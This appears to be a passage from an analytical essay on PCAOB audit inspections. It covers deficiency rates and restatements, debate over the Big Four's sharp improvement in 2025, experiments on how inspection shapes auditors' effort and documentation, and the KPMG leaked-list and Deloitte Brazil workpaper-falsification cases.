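Researchers have found it easier to show benefits abroad, where the PCAOB inspects only some auditors and the others can serve as a comparison. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015) found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after the PCAOB had inspected their auditors, a sign that investors trusted the figures more.

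### Findings on audits of correct accounts

Inspection findings should be the most direct measure of audit quality, since inspectors, unlike researchers, read the audit file. Church and Shefchik (2012), in *PCAOB Inspections and Large Accounting Firms*, reviewed the reports on the largest firms and found that the number of deficiencies trended downward from 2004 to 2009. But auditors often object that the findings have little to do with whether the accounts are right.

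The Center for Audit Quality has quantified that objection. From 2009 to 2022, inspectors reviewed 4,668 audits by the American firms they inspect every year and found 1,451 of them, or 31 percent, deficient. According to Teitelbaum, only 37 of the 4,668 led to a major restatement, in which a company tells investors not to rely on its earlier accounts. Even if all 37 came from deficient audits, only about one deficient audit in 39 led to a major restatement. The single restatement among 312 audits in 2025 was not unusual, since the number had also been in single digits in recent years, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026).

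Teitelbaum concludes that inspections confirm these firms' opinions 99 percent of the time. This conclusion is too strong, because inspectors who never see the client's books can't confirm its accounts. The count also leaves out smaller corrections, which are more common than major ones.

A more basic problem with judging auditors by how often their opinions turn out to be correct is that most companies' accounts would be roughly right without an audit. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 companies draft accounts with a material error, and careful auditors catch 16 of the errors before publication while careless ones catch only four.

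| | Errors caught | Errors published | Opinions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful auditors | 16 of 20 | 4 | 99.6% |
| Careless auditors | 4 of 20 | 16 | 98.4% |

Both groups gave correct opinions at least 98 percent of the time, but the careful auditors caught four times as many errors. Investors pay for that difference, which barely shows in a record of correct opinions.

Low restatement numbers don't show whether the findings were important or mere paperwork. The auditor in the goodwill example who initialed "growth rate evaluated" without evaluating it would deserve a finding even if the business went on to grow by exactly 3 percent a year. But a finding about an unnecessary test would also leave the accounts unchanged.

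The PCAOB maintains that it bases findings only on a failure to obtain enough evidence, not on disagreements with auditor judgments that appear reasonable. The auditors interviewed by Glover and colleagues would reply that the disagreement is about how much evidence is enough. The PCAOB's distinction is clear when the auditor has done no work, but much less clear when the auditor has compared a forecast with two outside sources and the inspector would have liked four.

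Researchers can check inspectors' judgments against other measures of audit quality. In *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?*, Aobdia (2019) compared confidential results of PCAOB inspections and of firms' own internal inspections with 15 measures that academics use. Only a few correlated with the inspectors' assessments, including restatements, audit fees, and whether the client had narrowly avoided reporting a loss.

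The link with restatements is reassuring because it means inspectors' complaints have some connection with errors that companies later admit. The other measures may agree poorly with inspection findings because inspectors pick up faults in the file that don't matter to the accounts, or because the academic measures are too crude to detect real faults. I think the second explanation is more likely for accruals, which depend heavily on the client's business.

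### Why the Big Four's deficiency rate fell

Between the 2023 and 2025 inspections, the share of Big Four audits with a Part I.A finding fell by more than two-thirds. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the figures for individual firms. The figures for other groups come from the PCAOB staff's update and *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026).

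| Deficiency rate, by year of inspection | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| Other US firms inspected every year | 53% | 52% | 18% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 35% | 24% | 26% |
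| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |

The best-known sceptic is George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's Office of General Counsel. In September 2026, Kramer argued on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that some improvement was plausible, but not this much. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the Big Four's deficiency rate would have been about 17 percent in 2025, or 14 percent if the trend is measured from 2023. Kramer had expected progress to slow as the rate approached zero, but it sped up.

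Luck can't explain the drop. Kramer calculates that if nothing had really changed, a fall as large as the Big Four's would happen about once in 14,000 times. But the calculation doesn't show whether the auditors had improved or the inspectors had stopped looking, because the odds would be the same either way.

Inspectors might have picked easier audits. The PCAOB hasn't explained whether its selection changed between the two years, and Kramer thinks Congress should ask. A change in the mix would have had to be enormous, though. Suppose that in 2024 three-quarters of the audits were chosen for risk and had a deficiency rate of 24 percent, while the rest were chosen at random and had a rate of 8 percent. The combined rate is then

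0.75 × 24 + 0.25 × 8 = 20 percent

Selection alone could have brought the rate down to 8 percent only if inspectors had chosen every audit at random. They still chose most audits for risk, and reviewed 64 at each Big Four firm, about the same as the year before. They could have chosen milder risks, but selection probably explains a small part of the fall at most. In April 2026 the PCAOB's chair described a new approach to choosing audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026), but it came too late to affect these results.

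Kramer suspects that someone removed findings. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and audit firms can ask the Board to change a draft report. All four firms' reports had the same date the year before, but in 2026 Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22. Kramer thinks the Board may have needed the extra weeks to deal with objections from PwC and EY. EY had the steepest fall, and the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, and the chair's chief of staff both used to work there. Kramer doesn't know whether either of them stepped aside from decisions about EY.

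The SEC could also have overturned findings, but Kramer considers this less likely. While the SEC reviews a report, the PCAOB normally publishes a version without the disputed passages, and no such versions appeared.

Kramer admits that this theory piles "one speculation on top of another". At a rate of 14 to 17 percent, inspectors would have found fault with 36 to 44 of the 256 Big Four audits, but the published reports describe faults in only 20. For the theory to hold, the Board or the SEC would have to have removed every finding against 16 to 24 audits, and the inspectors who wrote those findings would have known.

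The timing also counts against the theory. On September 25, 2025, George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, told investors that preliminary results for the six largest firms already showed a decrease (Ho, 2025, *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*). Logothetis and the other new members who approved the reports didn't take office until February 2026. Botic didn't say how large the decrease was, so the new Board could have enlarged it later, but it can't have created all of it.

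Inspectors may instead have gone easier on auditors from the start, which the dates of the reports would not show. They had reason to be cautious, because earlier in 2025 the House of Representatives had passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, although the Senate took that part out. The rate also depends heavily on how closely inspectors look. When the PCAOB told them to look harder at ICFR, the Big Four's ICFR deficiency rate rose more than eightfold from 2010 to 2013, even though auditors were, if anything, getting better at reporting weak controls. Less scrutiny can presumably lower the rate.

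The other rows of the table fit this explanation only partly. The rate at the smaller annually inspected firms fell even further than the Big Four's, from 52 to 18 percent, so any leniency wasn't limited to the most powerful firms. But the foreign members of the global networks did slightly worse in 2025 than in 2024, which would be odd if all inspectors had become more lenient. That comparison is imperfect because the PCAOB inspects most foreign firms only every three years, so the set of firms differs from year to year.

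As another rough check, the combined surveys of other countries' regulators found problems in 35 percent of inspected audits in 2025, up from 34 percent the year before. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* quotes the regulators' forum as calling this "a troubling trend". The fall in findings at the American firms apparently didn't extend across their worldwide networks. Large falls do occur in other countries, though. Canadian Accountant reports that Canada's inspectors made 22 significant findings in 41 files at mid-sized firms in 2021, and four in 31 files five years later. That fall, from 54 to 13 percent, had nothing to do with American politics, but it took much longer than the American one.

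The audit firms say their work got better. EY told Ho and Flook that its 5 percent rate was a "direct result" of a $1 billion investment in technology and talent, and Deloitte credited an approach that combines its staff's judgment with AI. In its annual quality report, EY called the result its biggest improvement ever (Cohn, 2026, *EY reports improved audit quality*). The firms have obvious reasons to say so, and the size of EY's investment doesn't show that the money was spent well.

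PCAOB staff gave more specific reasons for the smaller improvement in 2024. Large firms had required teams to work together on site for part of the week, trained junior staff more, closely supervised and reviewed their work, and added people to the head-office groups responsible for audit quality. Some of this should improve judgment, since a junior auditor can more easily ask a manager why a forecast looks odd in person than by message. But a head-office reviewer who knows what inspectors criticised last year might equally tell every team to add the missing documentation.

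Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* is more cynical, joking that the firms have "figured out how to audit to the PCAOB's satisfaction once again". The results for revenue are consistent with that. Inspectors reviewed revenue more often than any other area at every Big Four firm, and they found only one deficiency in 42 reviews at EY and one in 43 at KPMG. But a sensible auditor would also work hardest on revenue, because a mistake there can do great damage, so these results could reflect either better audits or better documentation.

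Restatements won't distinguish them either, at least not soon. From 2009 to 2022, 0.8 percent of inspected audits led to a major restatement. At that rate, the 256 Big Four audits would produce about two. If better auditing halved the rate, the number would fall to about one, a drop that could easily happen by chance.

Most plausibly, several things happened together. The rate had been falling since 2023, before the PCAOB's leadership changed, and it fell at firms of very different sizes, so auditors probably did change their work. Nobody knows how much of that change was better auditing and how much was better documentation. Softer inspection would explain the sudden acceleration in 2025 better than it would explain the earlier decline, and nobody has ruled it out.

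The PCAOB has not directly answered Kramer's suspicion, and the law restricts what it can disclose about individual inspections. Kramer had also complained that the PCAOB said nothing about what caused the improvement. In October 2026 its staff published a report on the 2025 inspections, and Logothetis said in a statement that Jha quotes that the PCAOB was "working to identify the factors that produced these results".

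Kramer suggests that clients' audit committees ask the firms whether any findings changed between the draft and final inspection reports, and request the comment forms for any that were dropped. If none were dropped, the Board can't have produced the fall by deleting findings. To learn whether the audits themselves had improved, independent auditors would have to re-examine the clients' evidence for a sample of audits from each year and see how often they reached the original auditors' conclusions.

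## Experiments on inspection, documentation and judgment

Researchers who study real audits can't choose which ones are inspected, so they can seldom rule out other explanations for how auditors behave. Experimenters can tell one group of auditors that their work may be inspected, tell another group nothing, and compare what the two groups do. Their studies provide good evidence that inspection redirects auditors' effort, but more mixed evidence on whether documentation improves auditors' judgment.

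### A game with two clients

Bhaskar tested whether inspectors' focus on risky clients leads auditors to neglect safer ones. In the experiment, 105 undergraduates at a large state university each played an auditor with two clients over 20 rounds. Bhaskar excluded nine from the analysis because they misunderstood the penalty for approving bad accounts, which left 49 who played without inspection and 47 who played with it. The instructions used neutral words, such as "verifiers" for auditors and "assets" for clients' accounts, so that students' views of accountants wouldn't affect their choices.

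In each round, the riskier client had a 40 percent chance of having bad accounts and the safer client a 20 percent chance. Players could spend one to five units of effort on each client, up to six in total. More effort cost more but made it less likely that bad accounts would look good.

| Effort on a client | Cost | Chance of missing bad accounts, safer client | Chance of missing bad accounts, riskier client | Penalty if reviewed |
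|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 20% | 40% | 150 |
| 2 | 375 | 16% | 28% | 125 |
| 3 | 400 | 8% | 16% | 100 |
| 4 | 450 | 7% | 14% | 75 |
| 5 | 500 | 6% | 12% | 0 |

Players then saw either a reassuring signal or a warning about each client, and reported its accounts as good or bad. Reporting bad accounts cost 500, which represented the trouble of contradicting a client. Reporting good accounts was free unless they were in fact bad and somebody found out, which happened half the time and cost 6,000. A warning was right 90 percent of the time, so ignoring one cost an average of

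0.9 × 0.5 × 6,000 = 2,700

Heeding it cost only 500. Bhaskar counted every ignored warning as a poor decision.

Players in the inspection group had a 50 percent chance of a review in each round, and 95 percent of reviews covered the riskier client. A review cost 150 plus the penalty in the table. They also knew that the experimenter would announce everyone's penalties to the group at the end, starting with the largest.

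Bhaskar set the payoffs so that inspection didn't change the most profitable choice, which was always to spend three units on each client and follow every signal. Raising effort on the riskier client from two to three costs 25 and lowers the chance of missing bad accounts by 12 points. A player who catches bad accounts pays 500 instead of an expected 3,000, so the extra unit saves

0.4 × 0.12 × 2,500 = 120

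Going from three to four costs 50 but saves only 0.4 × 0.02 × 2,500 = 20. Inspection adds about 12 to that saving, because this client has a 47.5 percent chance of being reviewed and the penalty falls by 25, but the total of about 32 is still less than the cost. Bhaskar could therefore attribute any difference between the groups to psychology rather than to players maximising their earnings.

| | Without inspection | With inspection |
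|---|---|---|
| Effort on the riskier client | 2.54 | 3.38 |
| Effort on the safer client | 2.40 | 2.27 |
| Poor decisions on the riskier client | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Poor decisions on the safer client | 7.3% | 15.1% |

Inspection clearly raised effort on the riskier client. The small fall in effort on the safer client could easily have been due to chance. Without inspection, players had put less than the most profitable amount of effort into both clients, so part of the increase corrected this shortfall. This supports the view that inspectors discourage shortcuts, at least where people expect them to look.

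Monetary incentives may explain more of the increase than Bhaskar's design suggests. If a player raises effort on the riskier client from three to five and changes nothing else, the expected loss is 60 without inspection but about 12 with it. Three remained the best choice under inspection, but a risk-averse player might reasonably have accepted the expected loss of about 12 to be sure of avoiding a penalty.

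### How strong the evidence of harm is

Poor decisions on the safer client doubled, which is the game's most worrying result but also the one with the weakest statistical support. The one-tailed p-value was 0.064, meaning that chance alone would produce a rise at least this large about 6 percent of the time. A two-tailed test, which also allows for a fall, would roughly double that figure.

The number of poor decisions was also small. Players seldom saw warnings about the safer client, because its accounts were usually good. Bhaskar's unadjusted percentages for that client correspond to 11 ignored warnings out of 125 without inspection and 16 out of 113 with it. For the riskier client, ignored warnings fell from 55 out of 536 to 33 out of 551, though this wasn't statistically significant either. Across both clients, inspected players ignored 49 warnings and the others 66, out of nearly the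 same total. If the results mean anything for investors as a whole, inspection did more good than harm in this game.

There is better evidence that the effect of inspection differed between the two clients (p = 0.021). Inspected players made significantly more poor decisions on the safer client than on the riskier one.

Bhaskar thinks anxiety about the riskier client led players to use cruder rules of thumb for the other client. After the last round, players rated how nervous they had felt. Those who had felt more pressure over the riskier client were more nervous, and the more nervous players made more poor decisions. But the inspected group wasn't significantly more nervous on average. Some players might have felt nervous because they knew they had been careless, although the results held when Bhaskar took their earnings into account.

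An earlier version of the game, with 44 players, produced a larger effect. Effort on the riskier client rose by about 0.8 units, and poor decisions on the safer client rose from 2.4 to 19.3 percent. Warnings in that version were always correct, so a player who ignored one was knowingly approving bad accounts. This looks more like gambling on not being caught than a lapse of attention, so Bhaskar made warnings less reliable in the main study.

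Bhaskar also ran the earlier version with 42 players who could spend seven units of effort instead of six, about what players had chosen in a pilot with no limit. Inspection no longer raised effort more on the riskier client than on the safer one, and it no longer increased poor decisions on the safer client. The harm may therefore arise only when auditors are short of time, as they often are in the months after clients' year-ends. But 42 players are too few to show that the effect had disappeared.

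*Costs and Benefits of a Risk-Based PCAOB Inspection Regime*, a 2024 study of real audits, found signs that auditors neglected clients with lower inspection risk when their resources were most stretched. It also found that auditors responded to inspection risk in ways that could benefit investors. Several of its tests separated auditors' reaction to inspection from their reaction to the risk of misstatement.

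The game penalised any effort below the maximum, which amounts to assuming that inspectors want more work than is worth doing. Every unit of effort gave the player better information, so players could not do paperwork that would please a reviewer but reveal nothing about the accounts. The game therefore tests whether inspection draws attention away from some clients, but not whether it makes auditors write defensively.

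### Where practising auditors plan to spend their time

Experiments with working auditors also find that inspection risk affects effort. Bhaskar cites one by Stefaniak, Houston and Brandon (2017), in which auditors planned more effort for clients with a higher risk of PCAOB inspection.

Winn (2014), in *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections*, also recorded what the planned hours were for. The participants were 98 auditors, nearly two-thirds of them partners, from two Big Four firms and a regional firm. Each played a partner dividing 1,700 to 1,900 hours among a large client, a small client and a future client. Winn told some that their firm rated the large client's risk of inspection as high, and the others that it rated the risk as low. Some also learned that they would have to leave the client after that year, because American rules limit a lead partner to five consecutive years.

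Winn analysed 85 responses after excluding people who had misread the instructions and a few who gave unusual answers. The large client had taken 1,440 hours the year before. Among partners about to leave that client, those facing a low risk of inspection planned to cut 62 hours, while those facing a high risk planned to cut only seven, a difference of 55 hours, or about 4 percent of the previous year's time. A high risk of inspection also increased planned hours among partners who were staying.

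The participants divided their time on the large client among eight activities, including planning, reviewing tests, reviewing the financial statements and documenting the work. Winn found that inspection risk detectably increased the hours spent on only one of these, documentation. This is the most direct experimental evidence that inspection leads auditors to document more. Unlike the public data on audit hours, it separates documentation from other work.

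However, Winn reports this result in a footnote to an additional analysis, and inspection risk had no significant effect when Winn compared the percentage of time spent on each activity instead. The auditors apparently planned to document more without clearly planning to test or review less on the same audit. Winn assumes that documentation does less than other activities for the quality of the current audit. Big Four partners supported this view in conversation, but the experiment didn't test it.

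Winn also tested whether inspection risk affected auditors' willingness to stand up to a client. In the case, an allowance for unpaid customer bills was probably $500,000 too low, and the client's finance chief opposed any correction, arguing that the error was too small to matter. Inspection risk made no difference to the correction that auditors proposed. However, the case was too easy to reveal much about their willingness to stand up to the client, since 94 percent of them proposed a correction and they tended to choose $500,000, the amount given in the case as most likely.

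Partners who had to leave the client worked fewer total hours, but spent a larger share of their time on documentation and a smaller share on reviewing the financial statements. This shift occurred without an inspector. A departing partner may want to leave a clear record for a successor, or may simply be tidying up.

Auditors who were departing in Winn's experiment planned to work less, but when Winn asked the participants about real audits, they thought departing partners would work slightly harder than usual. Interviews can therefore be an unreliable guide to what auditors will do, even when they have no obvious reason to mislead.

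Inspection risk can also shift work within an audit. In *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions* (2024), 182 experienced auditors planned the hours for a client's accounts. The experimenters varied the chance that inspectors would examine a particular account. When that chance was high, the auditors planned more hours for that account and fewer for others, even those with a high risk of misstatement.

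An American Accounting Association summary with the same title puts the increase for trade receivables, the money customers owe, at about seven hours. The risk of misstatement in receivables was the same for both groups, so concern about errors can't explain the extra time. This is clearer evidence of inspection's effect than an increase in effort on risky clients, where the inspector and the investor usually want the same thing. In the goodwill example, a team might test customer bills more thoroughly because inspectors have been asking about them, and so have less time to question the 3 percent growth rate.

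The summary suggests that regulators choose more inspections at random, so that auditors gain less by guessing which audits will be inspected. Bhaskar warns that this could backfire if auditors feel just as threatened but less able to prepare. Random selection might also lose some of the value of targeting. The University of Kansas' *PCAOB risk-based inspection consequences evaluated using new model* reports that when the PCAOB announced in 2020 that it would make more random selections, accounting professor Mike Wilkins questioned such a radical change.

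### How the form of a record can mislead its author

Documentation can affect judgment even when it takes no time from other work. In *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos on the Judgments of Audit Reviewees*, Agoglia, Kida and Hanno (2003) compared three ways of justifying the same judgment. Auditors assessed a company's control environment, which includes its managers' attitudes and how they supervise staff. The case came from a real client that had suffered a fraud.

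One group of auditors wrote a supporting memo, which argues for a conclusion. A second group wrote a balanced memo, which sets out the evidence on both sides. A third wrote a component memo, which notes the important favorable and unfavorable evidence about each part of the control environment.

Auditors who wrote component memos were the most confident that the company's controls would prevent fraud, although this format sounds the most thorough. Agoglia and colleagues explain that most evidence about a company is usually favourable, even when there is fraud, and that going through it part by part draws attention to more of the favourable evidence. The memo's format also affected the reviewing auditors' judgments.

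Suppose a company has 24 reassuring features and six worrying ones, including a chief executive who overrules the accountants. An auditor who assesses the features one by one might record 18 good ones and five bad ones. That list looks reassuring, but the chief executive may matter more than all 18 good features together.

This result suggests that requiring auditors to record contrary evidence may not cure box-ticking. Auditors who wrote the component memo had to include unfavorable as well as favorable evidence, yet they still reached the most favorable conclusion about a company where fraud had occurred. The PCAOB's documentation standard can make auditors keep such evidence, but it can't ensure that they give it enough weight.

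Piercey (2006), in *Somewhat Possible or Substantial Doubt?*, studied how auditors use language to reach the conclusion they want. Risk assessments in words were more biased than those in numbers, yet easier to justify. An auditor can defend calling an overstatement "somewhat possible" whether the chance is 5 or 40 percent, but a reviewer can challenge an estimate of 20 percent. The findings also suggest that documentation requirements can have unintended effects when auditors express risk in words.

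Workpapers already filled in with the previous year's material can also make auditors' risk assessments less accurate. *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy* confirmed this earlier finding in an experiment with junior audit staff. Copying last year's file is sensible for facts that rarely change, such as a warehouse's address. It's dangerous for a judgment such as "low risk", because the auditor then needs a reason only to change the answer.

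All three problems can occur in a file that looks complete.

### Answering for reasons, and paying for doubt

Requiring auditors to justify a judgment can also improve the judgment. Kim and Trotman (2015), in *The comparative effect of process and outcome accountability in enhancing professional scepticism*, told some auditors to expect to justify how they reached their judgments, and others to expect to justify the judgments themselves. The participants were novices and audit seniors, who typically have a few years' experience. Auditors who had to explain their process did better on four measures of professional scepticism, the habit of questioning evidence rather than accepting it. The novices gained more than the seniors.

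The study suggests that inspectors are right to ask how an auditor arrived at a figure, and that a reviewer who asks only whether 3 percent is reasonable encourages the auditor to look for support for 3 percent. But Kim and Trotman compared two kinds of accountability, so their result doesn't show that more documentation of either kind improves scepticism. Auditors might be more sceptical because they expect a conversation with someone who will ask questions.

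Auditors' judgments may also depend on who will see their work. In *Who's Watching?* (2019), 47 senior auditors and partners from one Big Four firm judged whether a client was likely to survive. Some worked under a joint audit, in which two firms share responsibility, some expected an internal review, and the rest expected no review. The groups showed no difference in how they reached their judgments, but with only about 16 people in each, the study could easily have missed one. Those in the joint audit were the least sceptical about the client's survival, which is evidence against the idea that auditors become more sceptical when another outsider will read their work.

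Auditors also have to consider how their own supervisors will react. *Research Insights*, a summary by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), notes that supervisors may judge scepticism more by its result than by whether it was sensible. An auditor who spends two days investigating a suspicious figure may look perceptive if she finds an error but seem to have wasted the time if she finds nothing, even when the suspicion was equally reasonable.

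Brazel, Gimbar, Maksymov and Schaefer replicated this outcome effect in 2019 and tried to reduce it, in a paper subtitled "A Replication and a Failed Attempt at Mitigation". If supervisors penalise doubts that turn out to be unfounded, a firm that requires staff to document their scepticism will tend to get written evidence of scepticism but little actual scepticism.

Firms could reward such doubts, and Bhaskar suggests that inspectors might also reward good audits. However, *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* found that rewarding auditors for sensible but fruitless investigations can make them less sceptical on later tasks, even when those tasks contain warning signs. The researchers think auditors regard the reward as a lucky result that won't be repeated, and so become reluctant to risk what they have gained on another costly investigation. A firm would probably have to reward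 such work consistently before its staff believed it was sincere.

IFAC also describes a 2015 survey by Westermann and colleagues in which auditors said that PCAOB inspections and reviews of workpapers increased their scepticism, while excessive documentation and tight time budgets reduced it. These opinions are weaker evidence than an experiment, but they suggest that an inspection could increase scepticism and also reduce it if it leads the firm to require more documentation.

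### Getting auditors to think before they conclude

Regulators often blame poor audits on a lack of scepticism, but they haven't settled how to measure or document it, as Nolder and Kadous (2018) point out in *Grounding the Professional Skepticism Construct in Mindset and Attitude Theory*. A firm that must prove its auditors were sceptical will naturally look for evidence it can put in a file.

Psychologists distinguish a deliberative mindset, in which people weigh whether to do something, from an implemental one, in which they have decided and are working out how to do it. An auditor who is still questioning the growth rate is deliberating, and moves to the implemental mindset after accepting the rate and starting to list the documents that support it.

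In *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates* (2015), Griffith, Hammersley, Kadous and Young tested whether putting auditors in a deliberative mindset would help them with difficult estimates. These auditors were better at identifying an unreasonable estimate, partly because they used more contradictory information from elsewhere in the audit. Experienced auditors interviewed for Griffith's other study said their colleagues missed this kind of information.

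The auditors improved because they approached the task differently, not because they documented it at greater length. Kadous has since said that auditors tend to think critically only when something prompts them to, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Understanding auditor behaviour*. A document can prompt critical thinking if it contains a real question for auditors to consider before they have an answer, but a box they tick at the end comes too late to do this.

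### Which records are likely to help

The experiments support records that make auditors explain their reasoning, commit to claims a reviewer can dispute, and consider the evidence as a whole. In the goodwill audit, the auditor might start a useful memo before seeing management's forecast, writing down what growth rate seems plausible and what evidence would rule out 3 percent. After looking at orders and industry forecasts, the auditor would estimate the chance that growth will be below the break-even rate of about 2.3 percent. The auditor would end the memo by explaining which piece of contrary evidence mattered most.

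Auditors are more likely to use a record to justify a conclusion after the fact if it starts from last year's answer, breaks a judgment into many small parts, or allows vague words in place of a view. The same is true of a memo written after the partner has accepted the figure, but the evidence on timing is indirect. It comes mainly from Tetlock's research on people who knew in advance that they would have to justify themselves, and from the mindset experiment. None of the audit experiments compared the same memo written before and after the auditor reached a conclusion.

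The experiments' finding about where auditors direct their effort applies well to real audits. Students, partners and experienced audit planners all moved effort towards the work they expected someone to inspect, and Aobdia and Petacchi saw real teams do the same before predictable internal inspections. The effect sizes from the experiments are less reliable, because auditors who allocate hours on a form don't have to find the staff, face the client or work the extra evenings, and the students had no professional reputation to protect.

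The findings of harm to judgment are harder to generalise. Bhaskar's result depends on a few dozen ignored warnings in an abstract game, and the memo and workpaper experiments tested the form of documentation, not its amount. In a real audit, a manager may also catch a weakness that a memo's writer overlooked. But auditors work under deadlines for months, which an hour in a laboratory can't reproduce.

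A more direct experiment would give two groups of auditors the same number of hours and the same client file, with a serious error hidden in an estimate. One group would have to document its work thoroughly enough for a PCAOB inspection, while the other would write only a one-page explanation for the reviewing partner. Documentation would have displaced judgment if the first group found the error less often than the second, and helped if it found the error more often. Repeating the test with extra hours for the first group would show whether any harm came from the writing itself or only from the time it took.

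## Cases of altered and backdated audit files

Some auditors have gone beyond writing needlessly long memos, which is legal, and have changed audit records after the audit was over or put false dates on them. The evidence of motive is unusually good for those who were caught, because investigators had emails, recordings and sworn testimony as well as the audit files.

### Finishing a file and falsifying one

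Some late changes to a file are allowed. Auditors may write up work they have already done while they assemble the file, which they had 45 days to do at the time of the main cases. They may also add to the file after that, if they are open about doing so.

In the goodwill example, the senior auditor who checked the 3 percent growth rate but wrote nothing down might notice the gap a week after the opinion. The auditor could then document the comparison, dating the page that day and noting when the work was done. Setting the computer's clock back to make the page appear older than the opinion would put a false date on real work. The auditor who initialed "growth rate evaluated" without evaluating it is in a worse position because there is no work to document. Any comparison added later would be either invented or new work passed off as old.

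The second auditor's lie is more serious because it hides that the opinion had no support. But a false date makes it hard for anyone else to tell the two auditors apart.

### KPMG and the leaked inspection lists

The PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected in 2013, or 46 percent, up from 34 percent the year before. KPMG tried to improve its results partly by hiring Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected the firm. Sweet arrived in May 2015 with confidential documents, including the list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year. The following account comes mainly from the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order whose facts KPMG admitted.

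Sweet testified that David Middendorf, who ran the head-office group responsible for audit quality, demanded complete loyalty to KPMG and told Sweet to remember where the "paycheck came from". The firm used the 2015 list to prepare some partners for inspectors' questions. It doesn't seem to have changed any workpapers, probably because it had already locked all but two of the files.

The next leak came on March 28, 2016, when Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspections leader who was angry about missing a promotion, phoned Cynthia Holder, a former colleague who had moved to KPMG. Wada read out the names of 13 clients whose audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Holder told Sweet, who told Middendorf and two other partners, Thomas Whittle and David Britt. KPMG had already issued its opinions on all 13 clients, but this time the 45 days had not run out, so teams could still edit the files.

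Seven of the clients were banks in a programme through which KPMG's head office monitored audits of loan-loss allowances, which are banks' estimates of the lending they won't recover. Over the next few weeks, Sweet, Holder and other head-office staff reviewed those seven files again and proposed revisions, and the audit teams decided which ones to make. Britt hid the purpose of the new review by telling the partners on all 35 banks in the programme that the head office needed more information to finish its work. Many of the people who revised the files may therefore not have known why.

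Inspectors had often criticised KPMG over the general loan-loss allowance, but their 2016 inspection produced no comments on it. The PCAOB even labelled two of the audits whose files Sweet had reviewed "positive quality events", meaning it wanted to find out why they had gone so well. Whittle worried that the results were so good that KPMG would struggle to explain a decline if the leaks stopped.

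In February 2017, Wada leaked a list of 47 clients, this time while the audits were still under way. Middendorf called the information "too good not to use". Sweet warned one partner about her coming inspection, but the partner suspected that the firm had confidential information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB before anyone had changed the relevant workpapers.

The PCAOB then inspected ten other bank audits to replace the compromised ones and found deficiencies in the work on loan-loss allowances in six. Suppose that the seven reviewed audits had each carried the same 60 percent risk and that the reviews made no difference. The chance that none of the seven would receive such a finding is then

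0.4⁷ ≈ 0.2 percent

This case is the clearest real example of inspectors rewarding the state of the file, though the comparison is rough. The ten replacement audits may have been weaker, and inspectors who had just been deceived may have looked harder. Still, a few weeks of editing probably turned several failures into passes, without making the opinions investors already had any better supported.

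It is less clear how dishonest the edits themselves were. The SEC charged KPMG with failing to act with integrity, not with breaking the documentation standard, and gave no examples of the revisions. Some may have better explained work the teams had done, while others may have hidden gaps in it. The review would have been an ordinary part of finishing the files if the head office had chosen the same seven files without a stolen list and the teams had recorded only work they had done.

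KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019), but the penalty also covered widespread cheating on internal training exams. The firm now locks its electronic files within two business days of issuing an opinion. The PCAOB later fined KPMG's former head of audit, Scott Marcello, $100,000 for supervisory failures, according to Compliance Week's *All David Middendorf articles*.

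In March 2019, a jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud, which means using electronic communications to cheat someone out of money or property. The jury acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the SEC. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, and both stayed free while they appealed.

Other court decisions then narrowed what counts as property. In July 2023, federal prosecutors conceded in a Second Circuit filing (*Motion Information Statement*) that the inspection lists had only regulatory value and so weren't property. The appeals court sent the cases back for dismissal that December, according to King & Spalding. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that the convictions of Holder, Britt, Sweet and Whittle, who had pleaded guilty, had also been thrown out by March 2024,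 after Holder had served eight months.

The SEC also dropped its own cases against two of the people involved because its enforcement staff had been able to open files meant for the staff who help decide cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Mix-Up Leads It to Drop Cases Tied to KPMG Cheating, Cochran* (2023). Whittle had settled earlier, and the SEC's *In the Matter of Thomas Whittle, CPA* (2021) barred him from practising before it as an accountant. None of the reversals depended on a finding that the leaks or the file reviews hadn't happened.

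### Deloitte Brazil's false workpapers

Auditors at Deloitte's Brazilian firm changed a file long after the audit was over to hide the fact that work had not been done. In December 2016, the PCAOB (2016) announced that the firm had knowingly issued false audit reports on an airline's 2010 accounts. Going Concern's *Deloitte’s Brazil Firm Covered Up a Couple of Bad Audits* identifies the airline as Gol and lists maintenance deposits and deferred revenue among the weak areas.

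Before a 2012 inspection, the partner in charge of the Gol audit, who also led the firm's audit practice, told junior staff to alter the workpapers to hide deficiencies he knew about. The firm then gave the altered workpapers to the inspectors. The list of sanctions in the PCAOB's *Attachment to Press Release* (2016) shows that auditors also altered a second client's file.

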